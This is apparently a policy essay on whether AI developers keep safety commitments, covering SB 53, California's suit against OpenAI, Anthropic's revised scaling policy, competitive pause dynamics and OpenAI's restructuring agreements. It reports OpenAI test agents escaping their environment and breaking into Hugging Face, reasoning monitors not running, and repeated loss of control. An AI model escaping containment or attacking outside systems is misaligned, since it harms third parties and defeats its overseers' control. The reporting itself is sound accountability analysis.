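In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires that, before such models are used at large scale inside the company, they have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place.

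OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, Fortune reported. It interpreted the safeguards as necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

The text of OpenAI's framework gives the company's reading only a little support. It lists each threshold, the associated risk and the required safeguards in separate columns. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the risk column, and the safeguards column has no such condition. Taken at face value, the requirement supports the Midas Project's reading. A judge might still find OpenAI's reading reasonable, and the good-faith defence could protect its public statements about compliance.

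No court has ruled on the accusation. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not take the case further itself. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, still wrote only that "some have claimed" a breach.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older, more general laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta's office began investigating afterwards and now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

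The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists unfair competition and public nuisance as legal grounds on its first page. In the unfair competition claim, the state alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state says OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face, and failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has also told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

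The nuisance claim is that OpenAI's testing endangers the public and that a court should end it, whether or not the company promised anything. If the state won only on that claim, outsiders would learn little from the case about whether courts will enforce safety assurances.

Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, and to its stronger safeguards. That is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI is unusually reckless, but a weaker one to the charge of deception, because rivals' experience has no bearing on whether OpenAI described its own monitoring accurately.

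Much will depend on which statements the state can prove false. A general assurance of "appropriate" safeguards would be hard to disprove. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, two months before the attack, was more specific. It stated that "environments are continuously monitored" and that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (egress is outgoing network traffic). According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning had not run on the evaluations involved in the attack. OpenAI could reply that other monitoring was running, and that the sandboxing statement comes from a passage about threats from its own staff. But if OpenAI has to argue over these facts, it can no longer dismiss its statements as optimism.

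The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices in question. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. At that rate, 400 violations would equal SB 53's $1 million penalty. If a court counted every misled customer as a violation, a million of them would bring the total to $2.5 billion, so breaking the older law could cost more than breaking SB 53.

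Two days after the suit, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains and monitors models from training onwards. A document published under such pressure is weak evidence that the company does this willingly. But if the descriptions are wrong, the state will have more statements to use against OpenAI.

### OpenAI's second framework

Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, just over three months after the dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex began, and named it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It kept the older Preparedness Framework as a separate document. The new framework contains no equivalent of the requirement that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking.

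| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to severe risks | Meeting legal requirements in California and the EU |
| How much harm counts? | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
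| What if a model reaches the top level for cyberattacks? | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Don't deploy the model unless safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
| Does it cover models used only inside OpenAI? | Yes | "In some cases" |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with outside evaluators | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" their input |

The most important difference between the two documents is whether OpenAI must halt development. Both define the top level for cyberattacks in almost the same words, so the same model would reach it under either. The older document would require OpenAI to stop developing that model. The newer one lets OpenAI approve continued development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and explicitly prohibits only deployment.

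Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one, and argues that the change "casts serious doubt" on OpenAI's commitment to whatever the new framework leaves out. On this view, a company confident that it will keep a promise would not object to a fine for breaking it.

When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, while the new document applied the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. A comparison of the two documents partly supports this explanation. The new framework covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, and in it OpenAI commits to publishing justifications for material changes. It is also only the public summary of what OpenAI gives the EU, so the AI Office may hold OpenAI to commitments that outsiders cannot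 read.

There is a good argument that a legal document should state only what the law requires. Suppose a company intends to have outsiders test every model it releases, but expects scheduling problems to prevent this one time in twenty. In a voluntary policy, it can promise to test every model and apologise for the exceptions. If it releases 20 models a year under a law that penalises departures from the policy, it should expect one violation a year. Its lawyers will therefore suggest writing that outsiders "may" test its models, even though the company still intends to have them all tested. A company unwilling to allow outside testing would get the same advice, so the narrow wording does little to show which companies intend to test.

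How a company treats the promises it left out is better evidence. OpenAI's record is mixed. In August 2026, as a model called Astra neared the top level for cyberattacks, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation and adopted new monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI took these expensive steps under a document that SB 53 no longer enforced, though the break-in at Hugging Face was putting pressure on the company at the time.

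But OpenAI had also said it would update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the top level. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI placed Astra at that level without updating the framework, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI could answer that it had announced safeguards for Astra, and that the framework doesn't specify where the safeguards must appear. Even on that reading, OpenAI was deciding what the promise required after it had the model.

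### Anthropic's separate compliance document

Anthropic divided its promises this way before OpenAI did. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and described its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go beyond the law or differ from it. Two months later, it dropped the scaling policy's promise to pause unilaterally. If that promise had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic to justify removing it, and California could have fined the company for breaking it while it was in force.

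Anthropic explained the removal at length, though it had no evident legal duty to. It has documented changes to the voluntary policy better than changes to the legally required compliance framework, whose earlier versions it has withdrawn. The framework's commitment to publish a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days meets California's legal standard but does not exceed it. Zhu notes that it follows the statute almost word for word.

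Two developers are too few to establish a general tendency, but both had the same incentive and responded similarly. Anyone relying on a promise should check which document contains it, because the same company may be fined for breaking a promise in one document but only criticized for breaking a promise in another.

### Fewer promises, better kept

Whether narrowing leaves the public worse off depends on what happens to the promises left out of the legal document. Suppose a company makes ten promises in a voluntary policy and has a 50% chance of keeping each, so it keeps five on average. A law then leads it to put only six of them in an enforceable framework, where it has an 80% chance of keeping each. If it drops the other four, it keeps 4.8 on average, slightly fewer than before. If it leaves those four in a voluntary policy and keeps them at the old rate, the average rises to 6.8. Even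 if its chance of keeping each of those four falls to 20%, the average is 5.6, still more than the original five.

By this count, the law helps unless the company drops almost all of its voluntary promises. But the count weights every promise equally, and companies have the most reason to leave out the ones that are expensive to keep. A promise to halt development could matter more than the other nine combined.

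A company can still face legal action over a voluntary policy. If OpenAI publicly described a practice from the Preparedness Framework that it was not following, California could still sue it for misleading the public, as it has over monitoring. But when a company moves a promise out of the legal framework, the state loses the simplest way to enforce it and has to prove deception instead.

Legislators could require particular safeguards, which would limit how far companies could narrow their promises. In June 2026, OpenAI instead proposed writing SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Developers across the country would then have to publish and follow a framework. But if Congress copied California's approach, each developer would still decide how much to promise.

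## Promises to hold back while competitors do not

How much a developer is willing to promise depends heavily on its rivals. Legal pressure to make a promise usually peaks around the day the company signs, while competitive pressure to drop it tends to grow afterwards. A company gives up little by promising to delay a dangerous product while the product is years away, but much more once rivals are selling theirs. Often nobody can enforce the promise. An opponent in a lawsuit can go back to the judge, but a rival or a member of the public usually has no right to demand that the company wait.

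A promise to hold back becomes more expensive to keep with each rival that hasn't made it. Suppose a company loses $200 million of business to each rival that goes ahead while it waits, and would lose trust worth $500 million by breaking its promise. With two such rivals, waiting costs $400 million, so even an unwilling company keeps the promise. With three, waiting costs $600 million, and the same company breaks it.

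### Two companies and a conditional promise

Suppose two AI companies, Alpha and Beta, each have a model that needs six more months of safety work. Each can wait or release its model now. The table shows what each would earn, in some unit of money. Both earn more if both wait than if both release now, because releasing both models early risks an accident that would hurt the whole industry.

| | Beta holds back | Beta goes ahead |
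|---|---|---|
| Alpha holds back | Alpha 8, Beta 8 | Alpha 0, Beta 10 |
| Alpha goes ahead | Alpha 10, Beta 0 | Alpha 3, Beta 3 |

Alpha earns more by going ahead whatever Beta does. It earns 10 instead of 8 if Beta waits, and 3 instead of 0 if Beta goes ahead. Beta faces the same choice, so both go ahead and earn 3. An unconditional promise by Alpha to wait doesn't help. If Beta believes it, Beta goes ahead and earns 10, and Alpha earns nothing until it breaks its promise.

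Now suppose that Alpha and Beta each promise to hold back only as long as the other does. If Beta goes ahead, Alpha follows and Beta earns 3, so Beta does better to hold back and earn 8. The same is true of Alpha.

This works only if each company can find out what the other is doing. A company that goes ahead in secret earns 10 if its rival doesn't notice and 3 if the rival does. If the chance of detection is *d*, it can expect 10 − 7*d*, which is less than 8 only when *d* is above about 29%. The rival also has to notice early, because going ahead too after the cheat has won the customers would do little to punish it.

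Even a company that is willing to hold back needs a way to verify that its rivals are doing the same. Suppose Alpha cares enough about safety to value going ahead alone at 6 instead of 10. It would now rather wait if Beta waits, but it would still rather go ahead if Beta does. With these numbers, Alpha should wait only if it thinks Beta is more than 60% likely to wait. A company that abandons a promise to hold back may therefore have been willing to keep it but stopped trusting its rivals to hold back too.

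Conditions are also harder to meet when there are more rivals. If a company promises to wait provided that all five of its rivals do, and each rival has an independent 80% chance of waiting, the condition holds only 33% of the time.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model became capable of certain kinds of serious harm, the policy required a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company couldn't keep up with the required safeguards. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical account by Mowshowitz in an AI newsletter, includes this wording.

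The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) already had an exception for competitive pressure, and that exception later grew. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces it to a footnote.

| Version | What Anthropic said about pausing | What it said about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | It would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
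| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | It would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | It might lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general commitment | It would delay if it had a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor could make a strong case for safety |
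| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | It would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too | As in version 3.0 |

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" such models without adequate protection.

Anthropic never paused under this commitment, but the policy affected what it built. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also adjusted requirements that were hard to meet. That same month, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by technically sophisticated employees. In 2024 it had disclosed that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). The delay was trivial, and Anthropic had reasons for both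 changes, but the changes show that it could meet a requirement partly by rewriting it.

By early 2026 Anthropic was close to triggering the stricter requirements of its policy. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have to make a detailed case that the model was safe. On 10 February Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, including the threshold. The timing probably looks worse than it was, because Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, recalls staff discussing a similar rewrite in January 2025. But his account also means that Anthropic publicly restated its commitment in May 2025 while staff were already discussing a replacement.

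### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. On this view, a developer that paused alone would harm the public as well as itself.

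In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models approached thresholds, but no one could show whether they had crossed them. For example, the models passed most of the company's quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic could have defined these safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

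The argument about ambiguous tests is fairly convincing, because it describes something that had already happened. The argument about rivals is more of a forecast, since Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". That argument also depends on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Leaders at every AI company can believe this about their own, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

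Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later accepted it. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it formally but eventually use the exception for rivals, or drop it openly. They preferred the last option, partly because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even if it wasn't. They still worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding transparency.

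### What replaced the commitment

Anthropic divided the old policy into recommendations for the whole industry and measures it would take regardless of what its rivals did. It promised to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, but it moved protection against theft of its models by states to the recommendations. It also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it explicitly called non-binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months covering public models and certain internal ones.

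An appendix contains the promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if it has to.
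- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These are conditional promises of the kind that helps in the payoff table, but they don't cover the most likely case, a close race with at least one careless company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead. In a close race, one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others, so the appendix requires no delay.

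The burden of proof has also moved. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. When nobody can tell what competitors are doing, the policy now favours going ahead, where it used to favour waiting. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often not have enough information to know whether a condition applies.

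In a version from April 2026, after readers had asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. It already had that freedom, and stating it commits the company to nothing. Another version later that month gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This is a real improvement because the company's managers had previously chosen the reviewers and only consulted the trust.

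Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, revised the definition of "highly capable", on which the first two promises in the appendix depend. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Version 3.4 requires either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of progress that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic explained that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they only made up for a slowdown from other causes. The new definition therefore excludes some cases that the old one might have seemed to cover.

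Anthropic has met some of its softer goals. It aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026. Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met this goal, and meeting a goal that helps a company protect its product is little evidence of whether the company would meet one that stopped it from selling that product.

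### Broken, or amended as written?

The case for calling this a broken promise rests mostly on what Anthropic's staff said about the policy. When an early critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act differently. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones.

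Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". Thomas thought the new policy was better, but wrote that the company and many employees, himself included, had shown "pretty poor judgement" in presenting the old commitments as much more ironclad than they were. Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move.

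Most of the critics whom Mowshowitz quotes did not want Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted to hold the company accountable. He can consistently hold both views, because a company that faces no consequences for dropping a promise that turns out to be inconvenient has little reason to think carefully before making the next one.

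Anthropic changed its policy without breaching the text. The policy allowed amendment, the board approved the change, and the company announced it instead of releasing a model in violation of the old rules. Version 2 also had an exception for rivals, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor behaved recklessly but then required it to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic said that no such situation had arisen, and it changed the policy under its general power to amend, which carried neither requirement. Careful limits on an exception restrict a company very little if the company can also rewrite the whole document.

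Anthropic used the policy as written, but broke the promise that many of its staff had told people it was making. Employees' accounts of what a pledge means therefore deserve little weight unless the company puts the same thing in the text. Thomas says no version of the policy made clear what "commitment" meant in a document that everyone expected to change.

An observer in 2023 could have predicted much of this. Anthropic had used firm verbs and had made the promise without facing an obvious threat, which was some evidence that it was willing to keep it. But the company could amend the policy, nobody outside could enforce it, and a pause would hurt Anthropic more with every competitor that caught up. The observer could reasonably have forecast that Anthropic would probably build safeguards it could afford, but probably would not stop on its own for long while others continued. Hubinger thought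 there was a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, which stood at about 0% by April 2026.

It would have been harder to foresee how little governments would do. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like by now. In effect, Anthropic had promised to act alone, hoping that a law would bind its rivals before acting alone put it at a serious disadvantage.

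### A delay that no promise required

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes rules for Congress to adopt and describes steps the company is taking without them. By 30 November 2026, Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring everyone to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

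This is better evidence of willingness than another promise would be, because Anthropic had dropped the commitment that might have required a delay. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt its own interests.

Whether six weeks meets that standard is debatable. Nobody outside Anthropic can check when the training would otherwise have started. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, listed less than two weeks earlier, rose by roughly 7% after the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend. But if investors welcomed the delay, it cost the company less than Amodei implied. Anthropic was also under pressure from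 the safety community. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

The staff moves that Nolan describes may be harder to reverse than the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A company can end a delay by starting the training run, but rebuilding a team takes longer. Amodei says Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, so outsiders can ask then what it decided.

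### OpenAI's clause, its computing promise and Google's weapons pledge

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

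That last condition is useful because it stops OpenAI from using the clause to drop its safeguards below a rival's. If a rival's safeguards would stop 50% of attacks and OpenAI's would stop 90%, OpenAI could drop to 60% but not to 40%. But if the rival then lowered its own safeguards, nothing in the clause would stop OpenAI from adjusting again. The public acknowledgement is the easiest part for outsiders to check, and OpenAI makes all the other judgements itself.

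In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a new team working on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Chips used for that research can't also train or run products, so keeping the promise would put OpenAI at some disadvantage to rivals that used theirs for products. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

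The 20% figure made the promise look easier to check than it was. OpenAI didn't say how much computing power it had secured or how it would spread the 20% over the four years, so it could have given the team very little at first and still claimed to be on schedule. The promise should also have become easier to keep as the company grew. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of what it had at the start is only about 2% of the total two years later. Yet the team reportedly struggled to get chips within the first year, which suggests that promising a fixed amount is no safeguard when every team in the company is short of chips.

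Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, lasted much longer. Google made the pledge under pressure from staff, and for a while it seems to have cost the company business. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so it may have withdrawn even without the principles.

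Rivals kept taking military work, and in December 2022 Google accepted a share of the successor contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta both loosened their restrictions on military use. When Google dropped its pledge in February 2025, two of its senior AI executives wrote that countries were competing for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

### Are such promises worthless?

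Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, says they renege on expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due", and that he can recall only one exception. The 20% promise and Google's pledge fit this pattern well. Anthropic's pause commitment fits it roughly, since the company dropped the commitment before it had to pause.

But the rule is too strong. Two days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic kept its limits on military use despite the Defense Department's threats. Mowshowitz credits the company for this, and places more hope in a company taking a particular stand now than in a promise to take one later. The distinction fits these cases, since the military limits applied to work Anthropic was already doing, while the pause commitment was about models that didn't exist yet.

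Defenders of voluntary promises also point out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and that California, New York and the European Union later drew on these frameworks in their rules. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic in all. Amodei describes hiring as one way practices spread between competitors. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think will help them get the job.

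Anthropic's policy doesn't deserve all the credit for requirements that AI companies publish something about risk, because some government would probably have imposed one anyway. Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint also suggests that voluntary commitments may have delayed regulation as well as shaping it, if they persuaded officials that strict laws were unnecessary. Thomas replies that the commitments were meant to make such laws more likely by showing that they could work. He adds that trying precise thresholds voluntarily showed how badly they worked before anyone had written them into law.

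The defenders have the better evidence on disclosure. Companies published frameworks, which took little effort, and legislators then made publication compulsory for competitors as well. But the American laws do not require a developer to pause when its safeguards fall behind, which was the most demanding part of Anthropic's original promise. An outsider can therefore reasonably expect that a voluntary promise to publish something will last, and perhaps become law, but can expect little from a promise to pause while competitors continue.

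Joint promises ought to do better, because each company gives up less when its rivals do the same. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies jointly signed the White House accord in September 2026, and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord lacks a reliable way for each signatory to find out what the others are doing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic had said in June that it wanted to help build systems for a credible slowdown or pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

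Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. If its rivals also let in evaluators, and the evaluators were free to tell other companies what they saw, a company that was holding back could learn whether the others were too.

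## OpenAI's undertakings to California and Delaware

When OpenAI changed its legal structure in October 2025, it made promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can go to court over them. Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce its earlier promise of computing power for its safety team. A year after the restructuring, outsiders can compare many of the 2025 promises with what OpenAI has done.

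### A plan that OpenAI reversed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019 its board created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money but capped their returns.

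By 2024 OpenAI wanted a structure that investors would find more familiar. The change took about a year:

- On 9 October 2024 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating too.
- In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now ran a rival, was already suing it.
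- On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.
- On 27 October 2025 OpenAI's agreement with California was signed. Delaware announced its decision not to object the next day.

The two sides explain the May reversal slightly differently. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes it to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta, presents it as the board's own decision after serious deliberation, though it mentions talks with both attorneys general.

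Investors were pressing OpenAI to change its structure. In the same letter, OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because its structure was unusual, and that the investments it did secure were conditional on changing it soon. OpenAI therefore badly needed the attorneys general not to object, so the agreement is weak evidence that it was willing to keep the nonprofit in control. Its first plan, made before the attorneys general had pressed for changes, is better evidence, and it suggests that OpenAI was unwilling.

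OpenAI had a reason for the first plan that was consistent with its mission. It argued that without more capital it would lose to companies with no charitable purpose, leaving the public worse off. But a company that believes this will want the freedom to put growth first whenever its rivals get ahead, and the attorneys general were trying to limit that freedom.

The two states won more than the concession OpenAI had announced in May. OpenAI was then offering the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a veto over changes to its mission. But OpenAI also explained in its letter that Delaware law would require those directors to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others affected by the company. By October, it had agreed that the directors would consider only the mission on safety and security. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain, the group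 critical of the restructuring, called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the first plan but still considered it contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

### The memorandum as a legal instrument

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) is a memorandum of understanding with 28 numbered clauses. It covers the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business it controls, now a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation owns only about a quarter of the company's stock, according to Claims Journal (2026), so its control depends on a special class of shares, Class N, that lets it appoint the directors.

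OpenAI's memorandum with California binds it much more firmly than a safety framework does. Both sides accept the authority of the Superior Court in San Francisco to settle disputes. The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework whenever it likes, but to get out of the memorandum it would have to persuade California, and its commitments to Delaware would still remain.

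It fixes no penalty, however. The amended Live Nation decree set a $1 million penalty for each violation, whereas a judge in San Francisco would have to decide how to penalize a breach by OpenAI. Bonta could presumably ask for an order requiring OpenAI to comply. He also decided not to object on the condition that what OpenAI had told him was accurate, and he reserved all his rights. In principle he could reopen the matter if OpenAI had misled him, but a restructuring gets harder to unwind as more people invest in the new company.

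The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of its Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that lacks required information doesn't count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal, but has no veto under this clause, so the Foundation can go ahead after the notice period unless a court has stopped it. Twenty-one days is short compared with Delaware's review of the original restructuring, which took more than a year.

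Several clauses also leave the important decision to the boards that they are supposed to restrain:

- The Foundation keeps control "so long as" it holds its Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. Doing so would presumably count as a change of control and require notice, but nothing more.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent. The company's board determines who qualifies.
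- The promise to stay in California is subject to both boards' duties under Delaware law and to the Foundation's ability to advance its mission.

The memorandum mostly grants powers without requiring anyone to use them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. If the committee never halts anything, OpenAI has still kept the promise. How much this power protects the public depends on who holds it and what they want.

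### Who holds the powers

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by a second set of critics in October 2026, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, the other two directors would need at least four of those nine to vote with them.

The Foundation's finances also give it a reason to be lenient with the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it made about $41 million in grants in 2025. If a delayed model lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose around $1.7 billion on paper, about 40 times what it gave away that year. Even a director who cares only about charity could hesitate to delay a model, because the Foundation's future grants depend on the company's success.

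OpenAI's history is a further reason not to rely too much on formal control. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its greatest power and removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. After nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed Altman, he returned, and the board's membership then changed. In its letter to Bonta, OpenAI argues that the nonprofit came out of this stronger, with five new independent directors, a tighter conflict of interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. These changes improve procedure, but it is still unclear what would happen if the board again made a decision that most of the staff and investors opposed.

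### What outsiders can check

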